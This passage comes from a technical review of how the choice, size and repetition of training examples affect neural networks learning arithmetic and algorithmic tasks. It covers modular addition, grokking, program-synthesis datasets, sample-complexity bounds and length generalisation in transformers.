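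In larger bases, networks eventually began to separate the answers within each group, starting with the largest. A base 1,000 network learned 95 of the 100 answers, and a few networks in other bases learned 99. But the base 1,000 network was right on only 43% of pairs with the answer 1, 74% with the answer 2 and 85% with the answer 3. Most random pairs have one of these three answers, so the network can have been right on at most about 60% of random pairs. A base 420 network that had learned only 38 answers was right on 96.8% of them.

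An exactly correct network would score 100% on both measures, so they conflict only while the network still makes mistakes. The training proportions influence which mistakes remain, and no set of proportions was best by both measures. Charton also tried adding 5% of pairs chosen to make each answer equally common to otherwise random data. In base 30, the network then learned 27 answers in 175 epochs instead of 660. In 17 larger bases, adding these pairs never increased the number of answers learned and often reduced it.

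### Mixing easy sums with hard ones

In modular addition, the sum wraps around at a fixed number q. Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024), in *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, trained transformers to add 16 or more numbers this way. With more numbers, the sum can wrap around more often and the task becomes harder. If 16 numbers are drawn uniformly from 0 to 256, about 94% of examples contain no zeros, so the training data includes almost no easy cases with many zeros.

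The researchers changed this by first choosing how many of the numbers would be different from zero, and then drawing only those. They compared uniform draws with a mix in which every count was equally likely, and with another that favoured long sums but still included some short ones. All networks had ten million distinct training examples, and the test sums were always uniform draws. An answer counted as right if it was within 0.5% of q:

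| Numbers added, with q = 257 | Uniform draws | Every count equally likely | Mostly long sums, some short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 95.3% | 98.9% |
| 128 | 1.3% | 92.7% | 96.1% |

For q = 257, an answer that is off by one still counts as right, so guessing would score about 1.2%. The networks trained on uniform draws had therefore learned essentially nothing. For the largest q tested, 974,269, an answer could be off by more than 4,800 and still count. These scores show that the networks learned to add approximately, but they don't measure how many answers were exactly right.

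Saxena and colleagues also introduced a new loss function, the formula that training minimises. Networks trained with a standard loss on the same mixed data scored 99.9% on 16 numbers, so the new loss can't explain the main result. The networks learned short sums before longer ones, which supports the view that learning easy cases is a step towards learning harder ones.

Curriculum learning uses the same idea but presents easy examples first and switches to the full range later. With 16 numbers, it did as well as the fixed mix. With 128 numbers and q = 257, it averaged 85.1% over eight runs, compared with 95.8% for the fixed mix, and its results varied much more from run to run. The researchers had tried many curriculum settings, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the difference.

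They argue that the training distribution should differ moderately from the test distribution, but three distributions are thin evidence for a general rule. They also showed that filling the unused places with another fixed number, such as 160, worked about as well as filling them with zeros, so zeros are not essential. This also fits the more direct explanation that a sum is easier when only a few of its terms vary.

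For parity, the exact proportions of short and long strings in training mattered a great deal. Saxena and colleagues trained networks on strings up to a maximum length and tested them only at that length, so they did not test whether the networks work on longer strings. Networks trained only on maximum-length strings did no better than chance at any length tested. Networks trained with every length equally likely scored 100% at 32 and 64 bits but 50.2% at 128 and 256. Networks trained on mostly long strings and some short ones scored 99.7% at 128 bits and 99.4% at 256.

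### Carry-heavy examples that fade out

The proportions can also change during training, as they did when Zarechnev trained small adders with additional long carries. In an earlier version, the carry mix, which sets how much of the data is carry-heavy, was 0.3 until the network predicted more than 90% of symbols correctly. The training program then removed the extra carries. About one in ten random seeds produced a network that could add.

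The later version raised the carry mix to 0.8 and faded it out on a fixed schedule, from step 10,000 to step 80,000 for a network with 74 parameters. All three seeds succeeded. Zarechnev says that when the carry mix was high, the old rule caused a loop in which accuracy rose, the program removed the carries, accuracy dropped, and the program restored them. A fixed schedule cannot cause this loop.

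If the true success rate were still 10%, three successes in three attempts would happen only 0.1% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. Its size is much less certain, because a method that works for only 37% of seeds would still succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time. We also can't tell which change was responsible, because Zarechnev changed the carry mix and the schedule together and reduced the network from 75 parameters to 74. A fair test of the mix alone would keep the network and schedule fixed and train many more seeds.

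### Networks that write programs

Training inputs can be harder to choose when the output is a program. In program synthesis from examples, a network receives a few inputs with their outputs and has to write a program that maps each input to its output. People have written too few such problems to train a network, so researchers generate random programs and run them on random inputs.

In *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019) studied Karel, a simple language for moving a robot around a grid of walls and markers. They reproduced an existing network that wrote a correct program for 73.52% of the usual test problems. Then they kept the same programs and changed only the grids, so that features such as size, number of walls and number of markers were spread as evenly as possible. Accuracy fell to 27.9%. On a narrower set, in which 85% of cells held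 markers and most of those held eight or nine, it fell to 0.04%.

The same kind of network, retrained on evenly spread grids with the original programs again unchanged, scored between 63% and 80% on the narrow sets, including 69% on the one where the first network had almost completely failed. The network could therefore represent programs that worked on these grids, and the first network's training inputs had caused most of its failure.

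Shin and colleagues use rejection sampling to spread out a feature such as grid size. A program generates a random example, checks the value x of the feature, and keeps the example with probability

(p_min + ε) / (p(x) + ε)

Here p(x) is how often the value x appears in the original data, p_min is the frequency of the rarest value, and ε is a small adjustable number. Suppose 90% of grids are large and 10% are small. With ε = 0, the program keeps every small grid and one in nine large ones, which makes the two sizes equally common but discards 80% of the grids it generates. With ε = 0.1, it discards 72%, and small grids make up 36% of those it keeps. If small grids were rarer, the program would have to discard a larger share to make the two sizes equally common.

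The original network also had trouble with some very simple programs. It was right on 99.24% of the test programs that contained only actions, with no loops or conditions, but on only 16% of programs consisting of a single action, such as one left turn. Every program in the original training data had at least two actions, including at least one move. A designer balancing the data by difficulty would probably not have thought to add one-action programs.

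### Familiar and unfamiliar generators

Clymo, Manukian and colleagues (2019), in *Data Generation for Neural Programming by Example*, compared four ways of generating inputs for programs that manipulate lists of whole numbers. Two draw random numbers, one from a range safe for the given program and the other with a preference for small values. The other two use a solver to find valid inputs, and one of these also requires the examples to differ in how they affect individual lines of the program. The researchers trained one network on each kind of data, using the same split of programs, and tested every network on all four kinds.

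On each test set, the network trained on data from the same generator did best. The four networks did almost equally well on data from their own generators, so testing them only on that data would have suggested that the choice of generator hardly mattered. Across all four test sets, the network trained on varied solver-made examples did best overall, and the one trained on safe ranges did worst.

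The varied examples were also less ambiguous. Clymo and colleagues found a different program, at least as short as the intended one, that also fitted all five examples for 15% of the sets drawn from safe ranges and 4% of the varied sets. For instance, if the largest number in a list is third in every example, a program that returns the largest number gives the same outputs as one that returns the third number, and more examples of that kind would not help a network tell them apart.

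### Sampling without knowing the hard cases

All of these designs use some knowledge of the task, and a person who knows which inputs are hard may already know much of the algorithm. This matters little in practice for addition, because the algorithm is known and the experiment is meant to find out what a network learns. It matters more when people want a network to learn a procedure that they do not understand.

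Some ways of choosing training inputs require more knowledge of the task than others. Log-uniform sampling needs only the idea that small numbers make easier examples, and the modular addition mix needs only the idea that short sums are easier than long ones. Making long carry runs common requires knowing how carries move. Even complete knowledge of the algorithm may not be enough, because which inputs are difficult depends on the method the network uses. For example, strings with 80 ones are hard for a transformer that counts but easy for a network that flips one bit. Extra examples can also displace useful ones. Adding large counts to the transformer program data fixed the counting task but made sorting worse.

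Suh and Timen (2020), in *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis*, try to reduce the need for such knowledge by searching for failures. They used the same list-processing language as Clymo and colleagues, and their search works as follows:

1. Choose random limits for the size of the numbers and the length of the lists, and repeat this to get many different distributions.
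2. Draw 100 problems from each distribution and measure how many the current network fails to solve.
3. Keep the distributions with the most failures, alter their limits slightly, and test again.
4. After several rounds, add problems from the worst distribution to the training data, retrain the network, and start over.

They compared this method with three others, using 300,000 training problems for each. Their own set began with 140,000 ordinary problems and gained 160,000 more over 20 rounds of searching and retraining. Each of the other methods did best on test problems from its own generator, but some did very badly on problems from another. The network trained on failures did reasonably well on all the test sets, and clearly better than the others on two sets with small positive numbers, which the researchers had designed to resemble problems that people write.

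All four methods used the same number of training problems, but the search needs much more computation because it repeatedly tests and retrains the network. It also depends on which properties of the inputs a person chooses to vary. Suh and Timen searched over four limits (the smallest and largest number, and the shortest and longest list), so their program could detect that a network fails on long lists of large numbers. It had no direct way to look for failures on lists that are already sorted or that contain repeated values. Suh and Timen recommend searching the largest practical space of distributions.

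### Test sets with the same blind spots

A test set designed the same way as the training data can miss the same inputs. If a designer balances both sets by the number of carries, a network may do well in every category and still fail on the longest carry runs, which remain very rare in both. AdderBoard's edge cases can confirm that Zarechnev's extra training on long carries worked, but they are less likely to reveal a difficulty unrelated to carries.

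Suh and Timen make a similar criticism of hand-picked test sets, which can make a method look better than it is because the researchers did not find the inputs on which it fails. A better check is to test the network on inputs from a generator not used in training, as in the cross-tests by Clymo and colleagues. The best check is to run the network on every input in a part of the domain small enough to test completely.

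Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, trained a network to decide whether the results of one database query would include the results of another, whatever the database contained. Computing the correct answer can be very slow, so they used a theorem prover to label a small set of query pairs. They then made 99 new pairs from each labelled one with changes that could not affect the answer, such as merging two variables in one of the queries.

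Five networks trained on this data averaged 94.2% accuracy on 500,000 new test pairs made the same way. The researchers then labelled all 537,477,120 pairs in which both queries had exactly two conditions. Accuracy on these pairs was much lower, although always answering "no" would have been right more than 90% of the time. The networks did even worse on a set of longer queries that the theorem prover had labelled directly, which had about equal numbers of each answer.

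### Problems with no efficient, complete generator

The database problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For example, a route through a set of cities that is shorter than a given length proves that such a route exists. A problem is in the class coNP if every "no" has a short proof of this kind. Most researchers believe that NP and coNP are different, and the theorem by Yehuda and colleagues assumes that they are.

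The theorem concerns any efficient program that produces inputs together with their correct labels, where "efficient" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Such a program makes random choices as it runs, and anyone with a record of them can rerun the program and confirm that it produces the same input and label. The record is therefore a short proof of the label, whether the label is "yes" or "no".

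Every input that the program can generate therefore has a short proof of its answer, so classifying these inputs is in both NP and coNP. If NP and coNP are different, no NP-hard problem is in both, so the generated inputs form an easier subproblem. The same assumption implies that there are some inputs the program can never generate, however many examples it makes.

Yehuda and colleagues also construct an extreme case, an NP-hard problem in which the first bit of almost every long input from any efficient generator reveals the answer. A network could learn to read that bit, score almost perfectly on every efficiently generated test, and fail on most of the actual problem. They only conjecture that milder versions of this effect are common in ordinary NP-hard problems.

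The result limits the training data researchers can generate, but it doesn't rule out a network learning an NP-hard problem from a suitable training set. It also doesn't show how many inputs are missing or that the remaining subproblem is easy. A slow solver can still label every small input, as one did for the 537 million query pairs, and an application may need only the easier subproblem.

This limit doesn't apply to addition, sorting, parity or greatest common divisors. A program can draw any input of a given length and quickly compute the right answer, so no input needs to have zero probability. The same is true of the logic problems that Zhang and colleagues used, so the limit can't explain why their networks failed on problems from an unfamiliar generator.

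## How many different inputs must a network see?

A program can generate unlimited examples of addition, but training on them takes time, and they still cover only some of the possible inputs. The number of examples a network needs is easiest to study when all possible inputs fit in a table.

Researchers usually study this question with modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number p, called the modulus. With p = 113, for example, 70 + 60 gives 17, and there are 113² = 12,769 pairs of numbers to divide between training and testing.

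### Late generalisation

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters on tables of this kind. Each number was a separate symbol that carried no information about its digits or size, so the network had to learn how the numbers relate from the equations alone. In one experiment, a network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of the training examples right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed close to chance for about 100,000 steps, then rose to nearly 100% by about a million.

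They named this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking". The delay was so long partly because they had switched off weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. In other experiments, networks trained with weight decay needed less than half as much data as networks trained with most other changes to the method. Even so, the result shows that a network that scores poorly on held-out inputs may improve with more training. Someone who stopped the division experiment at step 10,000 would have concluded that half of the table was not enough.

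Less data makes the delay longer. Power and colleagues measured this on a table of 14,400 entries, each giving the result of rearranging five objects twice. When the training set was around 25% to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the table added 40% to 50% to the median training time needed to reach 99% accuracy on held-out entries. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes training take five to eight times as long. A network with 99% accuracy can still get about 100 held-out entries wrong.

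*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) gives results for modular addition with p = 113. An epoch is one pass through the training data:

| Share of the table | Training pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or 20% | 1,277 or 2,554 | No grokking within 40,000 epochs |
| 30% to 50% | 3,831 to 6,385 | Grokking, which takes longer with less data |
| 60% or more | 7,661 or more | Immediate generalisation |

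Later experiments also found that networks generalise sooner when they train on more data. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), networks took about 3,500 steps to generalise from the smallest training set that worked, and only 500 from larger ones. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used 20% of the 9,409 pairs for p = 97 because networks trained on larger shares generalise without the delay that defines grokking.

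### Why the share alone is not enough

The same share of pairs can be enough for one modulus and too little for another. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained on 30% of the pairs for seven moduli from 61 to 149. All passed 99% accuracy except those for 61, the smallest modulus. For 61, 30% is about 1,116 pairs, compared with about 1,600 for 73, the next smallest.

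Mirrored pairs also help networks generalise. A random split often puts 20 + 31 in the training set and 31 + 20 in the test set, so a network that has learned that order doesn't matter can reuse the training answer without knowing anything else about addition. If half of the table is used for training, about half of the held-out pairs have their mirror image in the training set. *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) removed one ordering of each mirrored pair from the table for p = 53, which left 1,431 pairs. Networks trained on half of these reached at most 85% accuracy on the rest, but they generalised when trained on 80%. Raising the modulus to 75 brought the number of pairs back to about its original level, and accuracy improved but still fell short of 100%, so the smaller table explains only part of the drop.

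Some functions may need almost the whole table. Power and colleagues also trained networks on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and these did not generalise within the allowed training time even with 95% of the table. A short formula therefore does not guarantee that a network will learn the function from a given share of the inputs.

### A critical dataset size

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain grokking as a competition between two ways of fitting the training data. A network can memorise the examples or learn a method that works for all pairs. With weight decay, training minimises

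prediction loss + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Confident correct answers lower the prediction loss but need larger weights. Memorising another example takes additional weight, while a general method already gives the right answer. Memorising is therefore cheaper for very small training sets, and the general method is cheaper for large ones. At the critical dataset size, they cost the same.

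If the general method needs smaller weights than memorising to reach the same confidence, but takes longer to learn, the network memorises first and switches later. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random answers, which they could only memorise. For a given level of confidence, these networks needed larger weights as the number of examples grew, while networks that had learned the general method did not.

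The explanation also predicts that a network can lose the general method if it continues training on too few examples, even when all of them are correct. Varma and colleagues trained networks for p = 113 on the whole table until the networks got every pair right, then continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below the critical size, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero. The drop occurred at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay they tested, as they had predicted.

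Near the critical size, some networks generalise only partially. The researchers trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or about 12% to 16% of the table. At least six of the 200 ended with intermediate accuracy, such as 83%. Others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. Networks can therefore generalise from less than 20% of this table, and the runs that failed at 20% after 40,000 epochs may just have been too short.

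The critical size for modular addition also depends on the network. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), larger networks reached nearly perfect accuracy with fewer training pairs. Weight decay can't fully explain grokking, since the division network grokked without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may favour smaller weights even without weight decay.

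### Fixed features and learned features

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, explain the early failure in a different way. At the start of training, the weights stay close to their random initial values, and the network behaves much like a method with fixed features, known as a kernel method. Such a method predicts the answer for a new input x by comparing it with the training inputs x₁, x₂ and so on:

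prediction(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ · K(x, xᵢ)

K measures how similar two inputs are, and training can change only the weights λᵢ. In modular addition, the numbers are arbitrary symbols, so a similarity measure chosen before training does not reflect their order. This method would therefore learn the addition table equally well however the names of the numbers were shuffled.

Mohamadi and colleagues prove that this takes a constant fraction of all p² pairs, however large p is. With fewer pairs, the expected squared error is at least half that of a method that always outputs zero. A method can have a large squared error and still give the correct answer the highest score, so this doesn't prove that most answers would be wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether the same limit holds for the share of wrong answers.

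A network that changes its features can do better. For a two-layer network that fits the training data with a wide margin relative to its largest weight, they prove that roughly p^(5/3) pairs are enough for a low average error. As a share of the table, that is

p^(5/3) / p² = 1 / p^(1/3)

If p becomes eight times as large, the network needs 32 times as many pairs but only half the share of the table. The paper's experiments support this growth rate. It also fits the failure at p = 61, since 30% of a small table may be too little even if 30% of a larger one is enough.

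However, this bound cannot guarantee that the network gets every pair right. It limits the error rate to about √(p^(5/3)/n) for n training pairs, and n would have to be far larger than the number of pairs in the whole table before that limit amounted to less than one wrong pair.

In this account, grokking happens when a network first memorises with its initial features and then learns better ones. Mohamadi and colleagues found that the network's similarity measure hardly changed until the network fitted the training data, then changed greatly. Starting with smaller weights removed the gap between memorising and generalising but made training slower. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 70% of the pairs, in which changing only the scale of the initial weights switched the network between steady learning and grokking. These experiments suggest that initial weights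 play a large part in slow learning on tasks like this, although Varma and colleagues had expected the cause to be something other than large initial weights.

### Low average error and exact identification

Identifying the target function exactly can take far more random examples than getting a low average error. György and colleagues show this with functions that take strings of d bits and output yes or no. Suppose the target either outputs no for every string or outputs yes only for the string of all zeros. Both are linear classifiers, functions that a single threshold gate can compute.

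For any linear classifier, about d² random examples are enough to bring the average error below 1/d, apart from logarithmic factors. But the two functions above differ on only one string in 2ᵈ, so a learner needs on the order of 2ᵈ random examples to tell which one is the target. For 30-bit strings, d² is 900 and 2ᵈ is about a billion.

Their general bound depends on how often two candidate functions differ. Let q be the smallest probability, over all pairs of different candidates, that the two give different answers to a random input. If the number of examples n satisfies

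n < 1 / (2q)

then for at least one of the candidates, the learner fails to identify the target with probability of at least 1/4.

The proof uses the two candidates that differ least often. The chance that n random examples include an input on which they differ is at most nq, which is below 1/2. So more than half of the time, the examples fit both candidates equally well. The learner then can't tell them apart and must be wrong at least half of the time for one of them, so its overall chance of failure is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

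For example, suppose the inputs are two 3-bit numbers, a and b, and the candidates are "a is at least b" and "a is greater than b". They differ only when a = b, which happens in 8 of the 64 pairs, so q = 1/8 and the bound applies to fewer than four examples. Three random pairs include no equal pair with probability (7/8)³, or 67%. A learner that guesses between the candidates when it has seen no equal pair fails 33% of the time overall, somewhat more than the guaranteed minimum of 25%.

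For two 32-bit numbers, the bound is about 2.1 billion examples, even though the wrong function would err on only one input in 4.3 billion. The same calculation applies to ten-digit addition. If the candidates include long addition and a rule that fails only when a carry from the ones column passes through all nine other columns, q is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the bound is about 1.1 billion random examples, although one well-chosen example would distinguish the two rules.

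The bound guarantees failure on at least one candidate, which may not be the one we care about. A learner that always chose long addition would need no examples to learn addition. György and colleagues argue that common training methods are too symmetric to have some preferences of this kind. For example, swapping a and b and reversing every answer turns "a is at least b" into "a is greater than b". An ordinary feedforward network with random initial weights treats all input positions alike and treats yes and no alike, so it cannot favour either function. The bound therefore applies to each function individually.

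This argument is weaker for addition. Swapping positions or renaming digits does not turn long addition into the rule that fails on the longest carry runs, so a network could favour long addition. Whether it does depends on how training works, not just on the number of examples.

### Short programs and gradient training

One possible preference is for short descriptions. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2024) proves that, for inputs up to any fixed size N, a neural network can compute the same function as a simple program with loops, conditions, additions and comparisons. The network can be large, but it has a short description because its weights contain many repeated patterns.

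Suppose a program with L statements and V variables labels n random examples, and B is the largest value that any variable takes. Among all networks that fit the examples, choose the one with the shortest description. Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that its average error is at most of the order

L³ V² ln B / n

The argument is the same as for the earlier limit of ln|H|/ε examples. Few networks have short descriptions, so there are few wrong ones to rule out.

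For a program that checks whether a number up to N is prime, the error is of the order (ln N)/n. About one number in ln N is prime, so always answering "not prime" would give an error of about 1/ln N. To do much better, n has to be well above a constant times (ln N)². For numbers up to ten billion, (ln N)² is about 530.

This theorem limits only the average error, so it is compatible with the bound by György and colleagues. For the theorem to guarantee less than one error in N numbers, n would have to be larger than N. It also doesn't cover inputs longer than those in training.

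A more serious limitation is that nobody trains networks by searching for the shortest description. Trying every program in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with program length (Singhal, Malach and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-ERM*). An alphabet of ten symbols allows 10²⁰ programs of 20 symbols, about as many as there are pairs of ten-digit numbers. Gradient training avoids this search but can need exponentially more examples than the search would.

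Singhal and colleagues show this with a version of parity in which only some positions in a bit string affect the answer, and the learner isn't told which. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten positions out of 100. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices, so 60 examples would almost always leave only the right one. Gradient training still has trouble finding it, because any two different choices give the same answer on exactly half of all strings. A choice with nine of the ten positions right therefore scores no better than a random guess, and small changes to the weights give almost no indication of which changes would lead to the right choice.

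Singhal and colleagues studied a form of gradient descent that changes one weight at a time and uses new random examples at each step. They proved that the number of steps it needs to learn parity over an unknown subset of n bits grows exponentially with n. They also trained a 76-million-parameter transformer on 100,000 examples of ten-position parity. The transformer fitted its training data but did no better than chance on new strings.

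They then showed GPT-5 a set of 100 examples and asked it to write a short Python function that fitted them. They checked each function on 100 further examples and allowed up to five attempts. For every version of parity they tried, at lengths from 20 to 100, GPT-5 wrote functions that scored 100% on 10,000 new strings. Its functions did no better than chance on the parity of SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose output is designed to look random, and scored between 77% and 91% on a bracket-matching task.

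The comparison isn't entirely fair to gradient training, because GPT-5 had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, while the transformer started from random weights. But it confirms that 200 examples contained enough information. The failure also depends on the training distribution, since the networks that Saxena and colleagues trained on a mix of short and long strings did learn parity.

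### Combinations that the examples determine

Many algorithms combine simpler steps, and a network may have seen every step without having seen every combination. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define which unseen combinations follow from the observed ones. In their main task, the input is three symbols, and the answer takes two lookups:

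b = f₁(x₁, x₂), then answer = f₂(b, x₃)

Both lookup tables are random, so the network can't use regularities such as commutativity. It sees only the three symbols and the answer, not the intermediate value b.

Suppose that in the training data, A B followed by E gives R, and C D followed by E also gives R. This suggests that A B and C D are interchangeable. If A B followed by F gives S in the data, then C D followed by F should also give S, even though that combination never appeared. The coverage of a dataset is the set of inputs that such substitutions can connect to an observed input. A learner that relies only on substitution has no basis for answering inputs outside the coverage.

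One shared context is weak evidence that two pairs have the same intermediate value, because pairs with different values can give the same answer by chance. Chang and colleagues count the contexts, k, in which two pairs give the same answer, provided they never give different answers in another shared context. With 50 symbols, about 61,000 combinations could be built from lookups that appeared in training. A random sample of 5,000 covered every test combination at k = 1, but networks were not reliable until they had about 20,000 examples. With 10,000 examples, networks learned combinations with more supporting contexts much sooner. Accuracy on uncovered inputs stayed at chance, about 2%, however long training lasted.

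For n symbols, Chang and colleagues prove that a learner that needs k shared contexts must see about

n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

random examples to get every combination of known lookups right, apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 for k = 1, 2.25 for k = 2, and approaches 2.5 as k grows. In experiments with transformers, where the threshold was 99% accuracy, it was 2.26. Doubling the number of symbols therefore multiplies the required data by about 4.8, while the number of possible inputs grows eightfold. Transformers with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters had almost the same exponent, so making the network larger did not slow the growth in required data.

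A task with three lookups had an exponent of 2.58. When the researchers also trained networks to write out the intermediate values, the exponent fell to 1.76, because each lookup became a separate task with its own examples.

This helped less in another task, where the symbol x₂ is part of both lookups, so two pairs with the same intermediate value are interchangeable only if they also have the same x₂. Even with 50,000 of the 61,000 combinations, ordinary training did not produce full generalisation. Very long training (36,000 epochs) brought accuracy to 96%. Training on intermediate values improved the results but did not make them perfect under the conditions that gave perfect results on the simpler task.

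Algorithms such as addition have regularities that these random tables lack, so networks can sometimes generalise beyond coverage. The network that Lee and colleagues trained without any 5s in the units place still correctly answered 66% of sums with such numbers, although no substitution could connect those sums to the training data. It could have reused part of what it learned about 5s in other columns. Chang and colleagues list this kind of reuse as one way to generalise beyond coverage, along with properties such as a + b = b + a.

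### New examples or repeated ones

When a program can generate unlimited examples, it seems wasteful to show a network the same one twice. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, tested this by fixing the total number of training examples, counting repeats, and varying how many of them were different. One task was Charton's greatest common divisor problem, scored by how many of the answers from 1 to 100 the network had learned. Another was to multiply two numbers up to a million and give the remainder after dividing by 67:

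| Different examples | Divisors learned, after about 1 billion training examples | Multiplication networks with 99% accuracy, after 600 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 21 | 0 of 5 |
| 5 million | 38 | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 62 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 60 | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 37 | 0 of 30 |
| New examples throughout | 27 | 0 of 30 |

Networks did best with 25 to 50 million different examples, each repeated between 12 and 42 times on average. Those with very few examples overfitted: they kept improving on the training data while getting worse on new inputs. Those with mostly new examples had not learned much by the end of training. When training on multiplication continued to two billion examples, 5 of 19 networks with 100 million different examples reached 99%, but none of those that saw only new examples did.

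The benefit was less reliable on a third task, finding the eigenvalues (characteristic numbers) of 10 × 10 tables of numbers. Four of the 30 networks trained on repeated examples succeeded, and none of the five trained only on new examples did. An answer counted as right if it was within 5% of the correct one.

A network can also benefit from repeating only a small part of its data. Charton and Kempe drew a quarter of the training examples from a fixed random set of 50,000 and generated new examples for the rest. After 600 million training examples, these networks had learned 67 divisors on average, compared with 25 for networks that saw only new examples. Each example in the fixed set appeared about 3,000 times. Choosing that set more carefully helped little or not at all. Repetition helped only when the repeated and new examples were mixed in the same small batches. Charton and Kempe have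 no explanation for why repetition helps.

The choice of inputs can still matter more than repetition, since Charton's earlier networks learned 91 divisors from a better training distribution. For the same amount of training, repetition also means that a network sees fewer different examples of rare but important cases. A set of 600 million different random pairs of ten-digit numbers contains about 1,080 with a carry that passes through at least six further columns, while a set of 25 million contains only about 45. Charton and Kempe did not test addition, so their results don't show whether a network would learn more about long carries from 45 examples repeated 24 times each or from 1,080 examples seen once.

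## Does correctness carry over to inputs longer than those in training?

Every training set has a longest example, but long addition works on numbers of any length. No number of examples with up to 20 digits determines what a network will compute on 21-digit numbers. Some networks do work on longer inputs. For example, the Neural GPUs that Price and colleagues trained on 20-digit numbers could add almost all random 100-digit numbers. Transformers have been much less reliable, and most recent research on the question is about them.

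### Why longer inputs cause new errors

Attention compares symbols without regard to their order, so most transformers give each symbol a position code, a list of numbers that marks its place in the input. With absolute codes, the network learns a separate code for each position during training. If no training input is longer than twelve symbols, the code for the thirteenth position keeps its random starting values.

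In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add numbers of up to five digits and tested them on 100,000 sums at each longer length, with three seeds per design. Every network got all sums of the trained lengths right. With absolute position codes, the best design got 3.1% of six-digit sums right and no ten-digit sums. With relative codes, which mark the distance between two symbols, the best design got 99.9% right at 10 digits and 98.3% at 15, but only 18.2% at 20. Networks with absolute codes also failed on longer inputs when the task was to add each column and ignore carries, so carries were not the main obstacle.

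As with parity, a transformer also has a fixed number of layers, so it can't work through a long input one symbol at a time before it answers. Addition with the units digit first avoids this problem, because each new digit depends only on two input digits and the carry from the previous column.

Small error rates also add up over a long answer. If a network gets each digit right with probability 0.999 and its errors are independent, it gets a 100-digit answer entirely right with probability

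0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

If a network makes one error per 1,000 digits on average, and the errors are independent, it would get 98% of 20-digit answers and 37% of 1,000-digit answers entirely right. To get 99% of 100-digit answers right, it could make only about one error per 10,000 digits. A network can therefore use the right method at every length and still score lower on longer inputs. Its score falls faster with length if one error makes others more likely, or if the network's internal values drift as it runs.

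### Digit order and position codes

In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million parameters on 30 million sums of numbers with 1 to 40 digits. They tested the networks on 1,000 sums at each length. The best of ten networks got more than 98% of sums of 100-digit numbers right, though these numbers were 2.5 times as long as the longest in training.

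They wrote the numbers with the units digit first and gave each digit an index hint, a letter that marks its column. In ordinary digit order, 42 + 39 would become a4b2 + a3b9, so the network can line up the columns by matching letters. They also used relative position codes and randomised the positions. During training, the program drew position numbers from a range longer than any test input and kept them in order, so the training data already included the large position numbers that occur in long sums.

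Without index hints, no design worked on numbers longer than those in training, and some did poorly even on 40-digit sums. When numbers were written with the leading digit first, accuracy fell beyond 60 digits.

Accuracy on longer sums also depended heavily on chance. The ten networks differed only in their starting weights and all scored perfectly at the trained lengths, but their accuracy on 100-digit sums varied widely. Changing the order of the training examples or stopping training at a different step could also change that accuracy greatly. Tests at the trained lengths can't identify which network will work on longer sums, so choosing one requires testing on long sums with known answers.

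More than 90% of the wrong 100-digit answers had just one wrong digit, excluding those from two networks that failed almost completely. Independent errors would produce roughly this pattern. For example, at one error per 1,000 digits, about 95% of wrong answers would have a single error. The errors were spread fairly evenly over the columns and were about as common with carries as without. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues suspect they were caused by attention glitches like those found in the flip-flop task. A network with 268 million parameters did no better than the standard one.

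### Running the same layer for longer

Like the maze networks, a looped transformer repeats the same computation, so it can take more steps on a longer input. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), the number of loops depends on the size of the problem, and the trained networks stayed accurate on longer inputs than ordinary transformers did in copying, parity and addition.

Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition*, trained networks that decide for themselves when to stop. Their networks have one layer, no position codes and no index hints, although the numbers are still written units first. After each loop n, the network computes a probability λₙ of stopping. The overall probability that it stops at loop n is

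p(n) = λₙ · (1 − λ₁) · (1 − λ₂) ⋯ (1 − λₙ₋₁)

Training minimises the average prediction error over all possible stopping points, plus a penalty that discourages long runs.

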